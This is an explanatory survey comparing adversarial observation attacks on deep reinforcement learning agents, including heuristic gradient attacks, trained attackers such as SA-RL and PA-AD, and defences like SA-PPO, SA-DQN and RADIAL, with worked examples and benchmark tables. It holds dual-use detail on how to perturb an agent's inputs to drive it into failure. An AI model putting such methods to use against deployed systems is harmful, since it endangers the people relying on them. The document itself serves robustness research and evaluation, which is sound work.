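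Images required a different approach. For Pong, they reduced the screen to four numbers: the ball's two coordinates and the heights of the two paddles. At each step, the attacker could change one of these by a single pixel or do nothing, which leaves at most nine options, few enough for DQN to handle. The victim still received a full image, with the ball or a paddle slightly out of place. The method depends on knowing which features matter, and Sun and colleagues object that such features can be hard to obtain in many real applications.

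### Learning what the victim should do

An attacker can learn which action to make the victim take and use a gradient search to find the perturbation, so it doesn't have to learn thousands of pixel changes. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) does this in two separate stages.

In the first stage, they ignore the victim and train a new policy, π⁻, to earn as little reward as possible in the same environment. They call it the deceptive policy. For the walker, it might learn to throw the robot to the ground or run backwards. In the second stage, the attacker looks up what the deceptive policy would do in the true state and searches for the permitted observation that makes the victim behave most like it:

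minimise D_KL(π(·|ŝ) ‖ π⁻(·|s)).

The search for a perturbation uses PGD or FGSM on the victim's network. It treats each time step separately, but its target comes from a policy that has learned to plan across time steps.

The critic attack and Robust Sarsa assume that an attacked victim will go on earning about as much as an undisturbed one, which Qiaoben and colleagues call the pessimistic assumption. Their own method makes the optimistic assumption that the attacked victim will do about as badly as the deceptive policy.

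The deceptive policy chooses each move on the assumption that the victim will also follow its later moves. That assumption fails if the budget is too small to make the victim comply. Suppose the deceptive policy in the Pong example moves down with probability 0.90 and makes each of the other moves with probability 0.05. The divergences for the three observations are 1.81 for A, 0.73 for B and 2.39 for C, so the attacker chooses B, but the victim still moves up 38 per cent of the time. The game then continues from positions that the deceptive policy may rarely have visited.

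The method's theoretical guarantee has the same limitation. It applies, for a stronger attack than a given rival, only if the victim's action probabilities under attack come close enough to those of the deceptive policy. However, separating the stages lets an attacker reuse one deceptive policy against several victims and at several budgets, because the first stage involves neither the victim nor ε.

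PA-AD, by Sun and colleagues, trains its planning part by interacting with the real victim. A learned "director" takes the true state and outputs a target, and an "actor", which learns nothing, searches for the permitted observation that brings the victim's behaviour closest to that target. If the victim always takes its top-rated move in a game, the target is one of the available moves. For a robot, the target is a set of torques â, and the actor minimises ‖π(ŝ) − â‖. If the victim samples its moves from a probability distribution, the director instead outputs a direction, a set of numbers summing to zero that specify which probabilities to raise and which to lower. In the main experiments on undefended Atari victims, the actor takes a single FGSM step. The victim acts on the resulting observation, the director stores (s, â, −r, s′), and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates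 the director.

When the victim's policy is stochastic, the director learns only the direction in which to push the action probabilities, not how far. It doesn't need to learn the distance because Sun and colleagues proved that at least one optimal attacker always pushes the probabilities as far as the budget allows in its chosen direction. The proof assumes that the actor finds the farthest point, which a single gradient step may miss. For these victims, the actor also solves an easier, approximate problem, maximising the size of the change in probabilities plus a bonus for matching the director's chosen direction. Training can partly compensate for an imperfect actor. If the director specifies torques that the victim won't produce under perturbations within ε, it receives the reward for what the victim actually did and can learn to specify different torques.

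PA-AD is therefore both a trained attack and a gradient attack. Against a DQN victim, it can use the same kind of gradient step as the critic attack, but the director chooses the target action based on what has reduced the victim's rewards over whole episodes under attack. The important difference is that trained attackers plan over time while heuristics treat each step separately, and both can use gradients.

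The table gives the size of the learned part's action space for the walker and for an Atari victim with 28,224 inputs.

| Design | What is learned | Size of the action space | Access needed for training and attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russo and Proutiere | The false observation | Walker: 17 numbers. Atari: 28,224 numbers, or at most nine options with the Pong features | Rewards and repeated runs of the victim. No weights in the basic version |
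| SA-RL | The perturbation Δ | Walker: 17 numbers. Atari: 28,224 numbers | Rewards and repeated runs of the victim. No weights |
| Two-stage method | A policy that earns as little as possible in the environment | Walker: 6 torques. Atari: one of at most 18 moves | The environment and its rewards for the first stage, the victim's weights for the second |
| PA-AD | The target or direction for the victim's action | Walker: 6 torques. Atari: one of at most 18 moves, or a direction with at most 18 numbers | Rewards, repeated runs of the victim and its weights |

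## Why can attacking each step separately miss the worst outcome?

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes the earliest gradient attacks as aiming for large immediate damage. Sun and colleagues call such attacks myopic. The victim's worst outcome may come only after a step that looks good for the victim, in which case an attack that blocks every such step also prevents that outcome.

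### A two-step example

An example with two decisions can show this. Its structure comes from a proof by Sun and colleagues, but the numbers are only illustrative. The victim starts in state s1, where action a1 leads to s2 with no reward and a2 ends the episode with a reward of 1. In s2, a1 gives a reward of 10 and a2 gives −10, and either action ends the episode. Rewards are not discounted. Without an attack, the victim picks a1 with probability 0.8 in s1 and 0.9 in s2. By changing what the victim observes, the attacker can raise or lower these probabilities by up to 0.2 in s1 and up to 0.5 in s2.

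Without an attack, s2 is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 to the victim, so the episode is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.6.

The victim prefers a1 in both states, so MinBest lowers the probability of a1 to 0.6 in s1 and 0.4 in s2. State s2 is now worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, and the episode is worth 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 1 = −0.8. The critic attack makes the same choices. In s1, it pushes the victim towards a2 because a2 has a Q-value of 1, while a1 has a Q-value of 8.

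An attacker that plans ahead takes into account that it will also attack in s2. Under attack, s2 is worth −2 to the victim, which is less than the 1 point the victim gets for leaving. The attacker therefore raises the probability of a1 in s1 to 1.0, even though the critic rates a1 higher than a2. This lowers the victim's expected return to −2.0.

If the action-difference attack measures change by total variation distance, it scores the two directions in s1 equally. Probabilities of 0.6 and 1.0 are both 0.2 away from 0.8, so the result is −0.8 or −2.0, depending on how the attack breaks the tie. Using KL divergence breaks the tie, but still ignores rewards. KL divergence is infinite when an action that the victim sometimes takes becomes impossible, so the attack would make the victim certain of a1 in both states. The victim would then collect 10 points, more than it earns undisturbed. This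 is an extreme case, since a softmax never outputs an exact zero.

### What Sun and colleagues proved

Sun and colleagues used counterexamples to prove that four rules lack an "optimal formulation", meaning that solving them exactly doesn't always produce the strongest possible attack.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| MinBest (Lemma 25) | In some problems, none of its solutions is optimal |
| Making the worst action as likely as possible (Lemma 26) | In some problems, at least one of its solutions is not optimal |
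| Critic attack, or MinQ (Lemma 27) | In some problems, at least one of its solutions is not optimal |
| Action-difference attack, or MaxDiff (Lemma 28) | In some problems, at least one of its solutions is not optimal |

The proof for MinBest uses the two-step layout with general rewards. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards for a1 and a2 in s2, and r₃ the reward for leaving in s1. Let β₂ be the victim's probability of a1 in s2, and ε₂ the amount by which the attacker can shift it. With a slip in the printed formula corrected, MinBest goes wrong when

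r₃ > (β₂ − ε₂)r₁ + (1 − β₂ + ε₂)r₂.

The right-hand side is the value of s2 under attack. If ε₁ is the possible shift in s1, MinBest falls short of the better attack by 2ε₁ times the difference between the two sides. In the example, the shortfall is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2.

Sun and colleagues' counterexample to the worst-action rule is a choice between two states. The first is worth more to an undisturbed victim but loses more under attack. Its value might fall from 8 to −2, while the second's falls from 5 to 3. The rule pushes the victim towards the second state because it is worth less without an attack, even though the attacker could do more harm in the first. The same counterexample applies to the critic attack when the victim samples its actions. If the victim chooses deterministically from a list of actions, the critic attack and the worst-action rule are equivalent.

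The worst-action rule can also fail when there are no later steps to consider. Suppose three actions give rewards of 10, 5 and 0, and the episode then ends. An attacker who moves a probability of 0.2 from the best action to the worst lowers the victim's expected reward by 2, but moving it from the middle action lowers the expected reward by only 1. Both choices satisfy the rule, which doesn't specify where the probability should come from.

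The two-step example gives a stronger result about the critic attack than Lemma 27 does. In the example, only one pair of action probabilities minimises the critic's values, and it leads to −0.8, so none of the critic attack's solutions is optimal either.

Qiaoben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with small grids. In one, the victim has to move right from a certain cell to reach either a reward of 1 or a penalty of −1. An attack that always changes the victim's action makes the victim less likely to reach the penalty, so the strongest attack leaves the victim's action unchanged in that cell. Allowing the attack to skip some steps doesn't fully solve the problem, because when it does act, it doesn't consider where the new move leads. Qiaoben and colleagues can place the penalty in a direction that the attack never chooses.

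### The error is in the value of the future

Choosing perturbations one state at a time isn't wrong in itself. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proved that it gives the optimal attack if the attacker values the next state correctly. Their procedure starts with any estimate V of how much each state is worth to the victim, and replaces it with

V_new(s) = min over ŝ of Σ π(a|ŝ) Σ p(s′|s, a)[r + γV(s′)],

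where the inner sum runs over the possible next states s′. With γ below 1, each sweep through the states shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ, so the estimates converge to the victim's worst-case values.

In the two-step example, the unattacked values are 6.6 for s1 and 8 for s2. The first sweep lowers the value of s2 to −2, but still uses the old value of 8 when it updates s1. It therefore pushes the victim towards a2 and gets 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.2 for s1. The second sweep uses −2 for s2, so it steers the victim into s2 and gets the correct value of −2 for s1.

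The critic attack stops after the first sweep. Russo and Proutiere similarly describe heuristics as "a first-order approximation of an optimal attack".

Further sweeps require knowing where each action leads. McMahan and colleagues show that if the environment is finite and the attacker knows it fully, planning finds an optimal attack in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The walker has infinitely many possible states, so SA-RL and PA-AD have to learn from experience what each state is worth under attack.

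### A victim without a neural network

The neural networks that gradient heuristics exploit can't explain all the damage from observation attacks. In a 2021 gridworld by Zhang and colleagues, an attacker sends the victim into a trap again and again by reporting a neighbouring cell instead of the true one. The victim has no network. It uses a lookup table with the best move for every cell, which Zhang and colleagues computed by policy iteration, an exact method for small problems.

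The victim fails even though the table contains no mistakes, because the best move in one cell can lead into a trap when made from the next cell. Traps don't end the episode, so the attacker can send the victim into them repeatedly. An attacker that only kept the victim away from both the target and the traps would hold the victim's return at zero.

Zhang and colleagues use the example to separate two weaknesses. The first is a fragile network. To play Pong, a network has to extract the ball's position and velocity from the pixels, and a change too faint to see can make it extract the wrong values. The second is a weakness in the policy itself, which remains even if the victim extracts every feature perfectly. In the grid, the victim has no network and the false observation is a clear report of a real cell, so making a network less sensitive to faint changes can't help.

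Remembering past observations can help a policy withstand the attack. Zhang and colleagues computed a second policy for the grid that does this, using a controller with eight internal states, and it earned close to the full reward under the same attack. However, they designed it against that one fixed attacker, so a new attacker trained against the controller might still do damage.

The two weaknesses don't correspond neatly to heuristics and trained attackers. A heuristic could attack the lookup table by trying the four neighbouring cells and reporting the one that leads to the move with the lowest Q-value, but it could still misjudge which position makes the next attack easiest.

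One cell on a small grid is also a much larger change than one grey level on a screen. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, argue that policy weakness is rare in complex tasks. They prove that a permitted false observation can have a different best action from the true state only near states where two actions tie for best or where the optimal Q-values jump. If the attacker may use only false observations with the same best action as the true state, the best policy for the undisturbed task is also the best policy under attack.

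On this view, most of the damage comes from errors in what the network has learned. Li and colleagues construct a problem in which the learned Q-values can be very accurate on average and the victim can act well in almost every state. Even then, an attacker can trigger a bad action in almost every state by showing the victim a permitted false observation.

The argument that policy weakness is rare is less convincing for robots. The theorem assumes a finite list of actions, but the walker chooses its torques from a continuous range, and the best torques usually differ at least slightly between neighbouring states. Even with a finite list, the states where actions tie form a boundary, and a policy may spend much of its time near it. A controller balancing a pole, for example, constantly switches between pushing left and right. An attacker that plans ahead can also steer the victim towards such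 a boundary.

Even if a policy that is both optimal and robust exists, training may not find it. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, note that policy-gradient training is only guaranteed to approach a policy where the gradient is zero, which may not be the best policy. In their tests, robots trained the ordinary way earned high returns when undisturbed but were fragile, and trained attackers did the most damage to all four.

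### When the gap is small, and when it grows

The lemmas and the gridworld prove that step-by-step attacks can miss the worst outcome. They don't show how much this matters for a walking robot or an Atari game, because the researchers chose the rewards to produce the failure. The two-step example also lets the attacker shift probabilities equally far in both directions. With a real network, there may be no permitted observation that makes the victim more certain of a1. The best attack would then leave the observation in s1 unchanged, for a return of −1.4, still lower than the −0.8 from MinBest.

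Whether there is a gap depends on how much harm the attacker can do later. The table varies only the possible shift in s2.

| Possible shift in s2 | Value of s2 under attack | Return if the attacker pushes the victim away from s2 | Return if the attacker steers the victim into s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.50 | −2 | −0.8 | −2.0 |
| 0.90 | −10 | −5.6 | −10.0 |

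For shifts below 0.35, MinBest and the critic attack are optimal, because the victim still does better in s2 even under attack. The two-stage attack by Qiaoben and colleagues fails in the opposite way here. Its deceptive policy would lose 10 points in s2, so the attack always steers the victim there. With a shift of 0.20, this leaves the victim with 4.0 points, while MinBest would leave it with 2.8.

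More generally, the gap disappears for the critic attack when the worst action now is also the worst in the long run under continued attack. If the victim has only two actions, or chooses deterministically from a finite list of actions, it's enough that continued attack doesn't change the order of the Q-values. The simplest case is a task where actions don't affect later states.

Pong comes fairly close to this condition, because missing the ball loses a point almost at once and play then restarts. When Qiaoben and colleagues attacked an A2C victim in Pong, the critic attack and the action-difference attack each drove its score to −21 with a single gradient step. That is the lowest possible score, so planning couldn't have lowered it further.

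The gap between the heuristics and the best attack can be much larger when the worst outcome takes many steps to reach. In the original two-step example, the heuristics remove 7.4 of the 8.6 points that the best attack removes. Now suppose the victim has to pass through ten states like s1 before it reaches s2, and can leave from any of them and collect 1 point. Without an attack, it reaches s2 in about 11 per cent of episodes and earns 1.75 points on average. MinBest and the critic attack make it leave earlier, which lowers its average only to 0.98. The best attack steers it through all ten states and again brings the return down to −2.0, so the heuristics do only about a fifth of the possible damage.

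A trained attacker could also miss this outcome. Early in training its perturbations are nearly random, and a victim that reaches s2 under random perturbations does well there on average. The attacker may therefore learn to push the victim away from s2, as the heuristics do. The victim would then reach s2 in fewer than 1 per cent of episodes, so the attacker would have few chances to learn how much damage it could do there.

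## How much more damage do trained attackers do to undefended policies?

On simulated robots, trained attackers have lowered the returns of undefended policies further than any heuristic in the same tests, but sometimes only slightly. On Atari games, PA-AD beat or equalled every heuristic, while SA-RL rarely did more damage than random noise.

### Four simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues published the main robot comparison in 2021. For each robot, they trained 21 undefended PPO victims, ranked them by their lowest return under random noise and three heuristic attacks, and kept the middle one. They then ran each attack on that victim for 50 episodes. Sun and colleagues added PA-AD, using the same budgets and victims that Zhang and colleagues had released. Their averages for the older attacks match the earlier ones exactly, so only the PA-AD results are new.

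The table gives the average return under each attack, with the share of the natural return that the attack removed in brackets.

| Attack | Hopper (ε = 0.075) | Walker2d (ε = 0.05) | HalfCheetah (ε = 0.15) | Ant (ε = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,167 | 4,472 | 7,117 | 5,687 |
| Random noise | 2,101 (34%) | 3,007 (33%) | 5,486 (23%) | 5,261 (7%) |
| Critic attack | 1,464 (54%) | 3,424 (23%) | 5,761 (19%) | 4,934 (13%) |
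| Snooping | 2,234 (29%) | 2,786 (38%) | 1,637 (77%) | 3,668 (36%) |
| Action-difference attack | 1,410 (55%) | 2,869 (36%) | 1,836 (74%) | 1,759 (69%) |
| Robust Sarsa | 794 (75%) | 1,336 (70%) | 489 (93%) | 268 (95%) |
| SA-RL | 636 (80%) | 1,086 (76%) | −660 (109%) | −872 (115%) |
| PA-AD | 160 (95%) | 804 (82%) | −356 (105%) | −2,580 (145%) |

The trained attackers' lead depends on which heuristic they are compared with. SA-RL removed 5 or 6 percentage points more of the natural return than Robust Sarsa did on Hopper and Walker2d, 16 more on HalfCheetah and 20 more on Ant. PA-AD removed 20 points more than Robust Sarsa on Hopper, 12 more on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and 50 more on Ant.

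The other heuristics did much less damage. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, the critic attack did even less than random noise. Someone who tested the walker only with the action-difference attack would conclude that it keeps almost two-thirds of its return, but PA-AD leaves it less than a fifth. Someone who tested with Robust Sarsa would already know that all four robots fail badly, and would learn from a trained attacker only that they can fail worse.

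The trained attacker's lead is much larger among attacks that don't need the victim's weights. For Snooping, Zhang and colleagues trained an imitator on 100 episodes of the victim's behaviour and used the action-difference attack on the imitator. Snooping removed between 29 and 77 per cent of the natural return, while SA-RL removed between 76 and 115 per cent. However, SA-RL has to run the real victim repeatedly, which an eavesdropper can't do.

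### Running backwards

A share above 100 per cent means the return fell below zero. In the episodes that Zhang and colleagues illustrate, Robust Sarsa makes HalfCheetah and Ant stop moving, so they collect a small positive return. SA-RL makes them move in the wrong direction, so they lose points at every step. Large torques also reduce the return, so the return alone doesn't show how fast the robot was moving.

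Robust Sarsa's critic may be poorly suited to causing this kind of failure, because it learns from undisturbed episodes in which the robot rarely or never runs backwards. A trained attacker that makes the robot stumble backwards once can learn which false readings keep it running backwards.

Hopper and Walker2d leave less room for such a difference. A fall ends the episode, after which the robot can neither earn nor lose points. If a heuristic already makes the robot fall early, a trained attacker can do little more damage except by making it fall even earlier.

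### How firm the robot figures are

Most of the gaps between Robust Sarsa and the trained attackers are too large to come from chance variation between episodes. The weakest case is Walker2d, where SA-RL's lead of 250 points is only about twice its standard error. The standard error doesn't account for the choice of victim, though, and each row for Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD gives the best of at least 30 attempts. The table includes only one victim per robot, so we can't tell from it how much the lead would vary among the other 20.

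SA-RL beat PA-AD only on HalfCheetah, by 304 points. In theory, either method would reach the victim's worst-case return if its training found an exact solution. Their results differ on every robot, so PA-AD must have missed the worst case on HalfCheetah, and SA-RL must have missed it on the other three. The true worst cases may be lower than either method's results.

PA-AD's largest advantage over SA-RL came on Ant, where it chooses 8 torques instead of 111 altered readings. Sun and colleagues attribute the result to this smaller learning problem. The result also doesn't seem to depend on a particular weight setting in PA-AD's gradient search, since the return stayed between −2,239 and −2,597 when they varied the weight from 0.2 to 5.

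### The two-stage attack on the same robots

Qiaoben and colleagues tested their two-stage attack, which makes the victim imitate a deceptive policy, on victims released by Zhang and colleagues. They trained five deceptive policies and reported the median result, again over 50 episodes.

| Robot | ε | Natural return | Action-difference attack | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | Two-stage attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
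| Hopper | 0.07 | 3,290 | 1,869 | 2,808 | 637 | 112 |
| Walker2d | 0.15 | 4,491 | 902 | 1,299 | 880 | −30 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,102 | 1,799 | 339 | −658 | −315 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,861 | 1,648 | 413 | −493 | −841 |

Although the learned part of the two-stage attack never interacts with the victim, the attack beat SA-RL on every robot except HalfCheetah. A target learned over whole episodes can therefore be very effective, even when the attacker computes each perturbation separately.

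Some of these leads are less convincing beside the earlier table. On Ant, the two-stage attack reached −841, which beat the SA-RL attacker that Qiaoben and colleagues ran but not the stronger one from Zhang and colleagues, which had already reached −872 at the same budget. PA-AD went much further, to −2,580.

Robust Sarsa also did far less damage to Hopper here than in the earlier test, leaving it with 2,808 points instead of 794. The budget was only 7 per cent smaller, so the critic in this test was probably poor. A reader who saw only this table would greatly overestimate how much more damage trained attackers do.

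The Walker2d row is also hard to interpret. Its stated budget is three times the usual one, and the action-difference attack did almost as much damage as SA-RL. But random noise lowered the return only to 4,275, whereas Zhang and colleagues' random noise lowered it to 3,007 with a third of the budget. Either the noise or the budget must have worked differently in the two tests.

### Small control tasks

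Before either robot comparison, Russo and Proutiere compared a trained attacker with a gradient heuristic on four smaller tasks. For the heuristic, they used the attack by Pattanaik and colleagues, which they found to be the strongest of the gradient attacks. The table shows the change in discounted reward at ε = 0.05 for the victim that each attacker trained on. In lunar lander, the victim has to land a small spacecraft. In the continuous version of mountain car, it can choose any engine force within a range.

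| Task | Victim | Gradient heuristic | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | DQN | −14.5% | −49.9% |
| Cart-pole | DQN | −6.3% | −16.5% |
| Mountain car, continuous | DDPG | −1.0% | −10.4% |
| Lunar lander | DDPG | +0.4% | −17.9% |

The trained attacker did at least two and a half times as much damage as the heuristic in every task. The heuristic did almost no damage to the two DDPG victims. Russo and Proutiere suggest that DDPG produces smoother policies, whose actions change less when the input changes slightly. They also tested DQN victims with memory, which lost less under both attacks. In mountain car, for example, the DQN victim with memory lost 8 per cent to the heuristic and 17 per cent to the trained attacker.

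A trained attacker can do less damage to a victim it hasn't trained on. In mountain car, the average loss across all the DQN victims was 28.5 per cent instead of 49.9. In cart-pole and continuous mountain car, the loss hardly changed.

Russo and Proutiere also computed the best attack exactly on a 6 × 6 grid, where the victim loses a point per step until it reaches one of two corners. The attacker could report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one. Under the best attack, the victim never finished from 27 of the 34 possible starting cells. A version of the critic attack had the same effect from 26 cells and a version of MinBest from only 10, so choosing the right heuristic mattered far more here than planning ahead.

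### Atari games

Sun and colleagues compared attacks on seven DQN victims and six A2C victims over 1,000 episodes each. SA-RL and PA-AD used the same learning algorithm and number of training steps. The random attacker moved every pixel up or down by the full budget. The critic attack (MinQ) needs Q-values, which an A2C victim doesn't provide.

| Victim and game | ε | Natural | Random | MinBest | MinBest with momentum | MinQ | MaxDiff | SA-RL | PA-AD |
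|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 53 | 52 | 88 | 95 | 94 | 19 |
| DQN, Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −10 | −14 | 14 | 15 | 20 | −21 |
| DQN, RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 | 15,823 | 5,765 | 36,074 | 43,615 | 0 |
| DQN, Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 22 | 34 | 9 |
| DQN, Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 3,820 | 2,337 | 6,468 | 5,718 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
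| DQN, Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 1,650 | 819 | 775 | 938 | 869 | 1,693 | 256 |
| DQN, Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 221 | 30 | 26 | 88 | 130 | 202 | 0 |
| A2C, Breakout | 0.0005 | 356 | 355 | 86 | 74 | – | 304 | 353 | 44 |
| A2C, Seaquest | 0.005 | 1,752 | 1,752 | 356 | 179 | – | 46 | 1,752 | 4 |
| A2C, Pong | 0.0005 | 20 | 20 | −4 | −11 | – | 18 | 20 | −13 |
| A2C, Alien | 0.001 | 1,615 | 1,629 | 1,062 | 940 | – | 1,482 | 1,661 | 507 |
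| A2C, Tutankham | 0.001 | 258 | 260 | 139 | 134 | – | 196 | 260 | 71 |
| A2C, RoadRunner | 0.002 | 34,367 | 35,851 | 9,198 | 5,410 | – | 31,856 | 36,550 | 2,773 |

The victim's average score is lowest under PA-AD in every row. Against the DQN victim in Pong, PA-AD cut the score from a perfect 21 to −21, the worst possible, with changes of about a twentieth of a grey level. MinBest cut it to −10 with the same budget. Both attacks computed only one gradient step per frame, so PA-AD's advantage came from its objective, not a longer search. The momentum version of MinBest took ten steps and only reached −14.

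PA-AD's lead varies a lot. In Alien, the best heuristic removed 52 per cent of the DQN victim's score and PA-AD removed 84 per cent. In Seaquest, the DQN victim scored 2,337 under momentum and 2,304 under PA-AD, a difference smaller than its standard error. In Pong, PA-AD led by only two points against the A2C victim.

The best heuristic also changes from game to game. Momentum was best or tied for best in 11 of the 13 rows, but in RoadRunner, MinQ left the DQN victim with about a third as many points as Momentum did. MaxDiff was usually weak, yet it did nearly as much damage as PA-AD to the A2C victim in Seaquest. A tester who ran only one heuristic could therefore greatly overestimate a victim's worst-case score.

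### Why SA-RL failed on images

SA-RL left the DQN victim in Pong with 20 points out of 21. In Seaquest, it cut the victim's score by 23 per cent, but random noise did the same. Its best result compared with noise was in Tutankham, where it lowered the score to 202 and noise lowered it to 221.

The number of pixels probably explains most of this. SA-RL begins with nearly random changes to 28,224 inputs, and their effects on the victim mostly cancel out. Almost every early perturbation therefore yields about the same reward, which gives the attacker little to learn from. PA-AD's gradient step turns even a poor choice of target into a perturbation that strongly affects the victim. Sun and colleagues gave both methods equal training, so their result doesn't rule out SA-RL succeeding with far more training or a better network design.

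Russo and Proutiere's attacker avoided the problem in Pong by moving the ball or a paddle by one pixel. After about 500 training episodes, it had lowered a DQN victim's score from the maximum to close to −20. An attacker can therefore learn to beat an image-based victim without access to its weights if it has only a few sensible changes to choose from.

That result isn't directly comparable with the table. Russo and Proutiere report a change of ε = 0.013 for the whole image, but the few pixels along an object's edge must change by much more. Their attacker altered one frame at a time using ordinary 8-bit pixel values, whereas earlier gradient attacks changed all four input frames with much finer precision. In slides for the 2021 conference version, Russo and Proutiere call feature extraction the best solution computationally but note that rebuilding an image from altered features isn't trivial.

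### Larger budgets narrow the gap

With no budget, all attacks are harmless, and with a large enough one, several will drive the victim to the lowest possible score. A trained attacker can show a clear lead only between these extremes. Sun and colleagues varied the budget in three games for each type of victim and found that PA-AD stayed ahead throughout.

Qiaoben and colleagues used looser budgets on Atari, limiting the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel. Random noise alone more than halved their DQN victim's scores in Space Invaders and Beam Rider. In Pong, heuristics lowered the scores of DQN and A2C victims to −21 and that of a PPO victim to −19. In the other three games, the best heuristic removed between 73 and 99 per cent of the score, depending on the victim.

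The two-stage attack could therefore do little more damage in most cases. Its clearest gain was against the DQN victim in Space Invaders, which scored 0 under the two-stage attack and 80 under the best heuristic. For the A2C victim in Beam Rider, the corresponding scores were 188 and 208, too close to distinguish with only five episodes per attack. Qiaoben and colleagues didn't run SA-RL on these games because they considered learning-based attacks too inefficient for images.

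Newer work can use even larger image budgets. *RobustRLlib* allows a budget of eight grey levels in a car-racing task, more than 150 times what PA-AD needed to make the DQN victim lose every point in Pong.

### Newer evidence

These comparisons date from 2019 to 2022, and some newer papers focus on defences. For example, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) tests defended policies against a large and varied set of adaptive attackers.

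*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces an attack that uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The attack did more damage to undefended PPO victims than the action-difference attack did in a driving task, and more than a PGD attack with a budget of one grey level did in Pong. So the older heuristics can miss serious failures, but these results don't show whether the new attack is stronger than PA-AD.

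*CIVA* (2026) uses PA-AD as a baseline against image-based agents that learn a model of their environment. However, the procedure it gives for PA-AD trains a network to output the perturbation directly, with no separate gradient step. SA-RL uses the same design, which failed on Atari images. If the experiments followed this procedure, a poor result for the baseline would be weak evidence against PA-AD.

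*Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (Chen, Liu and Katz, 2026) added a constant to one reading at a time on an undefended Hopper policy trained with PPO, whose natural return was 3,548. Adding 0.4 to the torso's angular velocity lowered the return to 415, while adding the same amount to the torso's angle had no harmful effect. These offsets are larger than the usual Hopper budget of 0.075, so the results can't be compared directly with those of the earlier attacks. Still, using the same ε for every reading can allow a harmless change to one reading and a very damaging change to another.

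Chen and colleagues point out that a robot is more sensitive to false readings when it is about to fall than when it is stable, so they propose a limit that varies with the reading and the robot's current state.

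## What happened to policies that had passed gradient attacks?

Several training methods make a policy much harder to attack with gradients. In some tests, the resulting policies lost almost no return under heuristics that do great damage to an undefended policy. Trained attackers later severely reduced the returns of some of them. One defended Ant policy kept about four-fifths of its return under the strongest heuristic, but PA-AD, a trained attacker, drove its return far below zero. Other defended policies lost little or no return under any attack tested.

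### How the defences work

Most of these defences limit how much a small change in the observation can change the policy's output. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues did this for PPO robots by adding a penalty to the training objective, and called the method SA-PPO ("SA" stands for state-adversarial). For each state s that the robot visits, the penalty is

(κ/2) · max over ŝ of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)).

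κ sets the strength of the penalty. The rest of the expression is the same weighted distance between average actions that the action-difference attack maximises. A good result against that attack therefore shows little more than that the training worked.

Zhang and colleagues estimated the maximum in two ways. The first, a noisy gradient search, finds a bad observation but may miss a worse one. The second, a convex relaxation as in Robust Sarsa, gives a guaranteed upper bound, which training then lowers.

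Their method for DQN victims, SA-DQN, protects the choice of action. If a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the true state, the penalty is

max{max over ŝ and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c},

where c is a small positive constant. The penalty reaches its minimum once a* leads every other action by at least c in every permitted observation. A convex relaxation can also prove that no permitted perturbation changes the action in a given frame. The action certification rate is the share of frames for which such a proof exists.

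*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed RADIAL, which works with DQN, PPO and A3C, a relative of A2C that collects experience in parallel. RADIAL takes the range that ε allows for each input and calculates, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each output. Suppose that in the Pong example, the Q-value across all permitted frames is between 0.7 and 0.9 for moving up and between 0.5 and 0.65 for staying still. Then no permitted frame can give staying still the higher Q-value. If the two ranges overlapped, an attacker might be able to switch the action, so RADIAL's training loss discourages overlap.

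An older approach is to attack the policy while it trains. Pattanaik and colleagues trained policies on observations perturbed by their critic attack. This prepares a policy for the perturbations the attack finds, but does not guarantee robustness to others.

### What the first tests covered

SA-PPO and SA-DQN appeared before SA-RL, so their first tests used only heuristics and random noise. Zhang and colleagues tested SA-PPO with noise, the critic attack, the action-difference attack, Robust Sarsa and a hybrid of the last two. For robots trained with the convex relaxation, noise and the critic attack cut the return by at most 3 per cent, and the action-difference attack cut it by at most 7 per cent. Robust Sarsa and the hybrid did far more damage. The stronger of the two cut the return by 27 per cent on Humanoid, 54 per cent on Walker2d and 67 per cent on Hopper, so the defended Hopper policy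 had never really passed the heuristic tests.

The results for SA-DQN looked much better. Zhang and colleagues attacked both SA-DQN and an undefended DQN with ten steps of PGD and a budget of one grey level, 1/255. The undefended DQN fell to the lowest possible score in Pong and to zero in Freeway and RoadRunner. SA-DQN kept its full score in all three games. Increasing the attack to 50 steps made no difference.

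According to Sun and colleagues, the PGD attacks in the original SA-DQN and RADIAL tests were the same as MinBest with a PGD search. Oikarinen and colleagues also introduced Greedy Worst-Case Reward, a test that assumes the victim always takes the lowest-rated action that the output ranges leave possible. This can include actions that no real perturbation could cause. But the test chooses each action separately, so it can miss a trap that the victim reaches through a good move, as in the two-step example.

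In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues describe the earlier work by Pattanaik and colleagues as focused mainly on changes to the environment, with only limited tests against relatively weak observation attacks.

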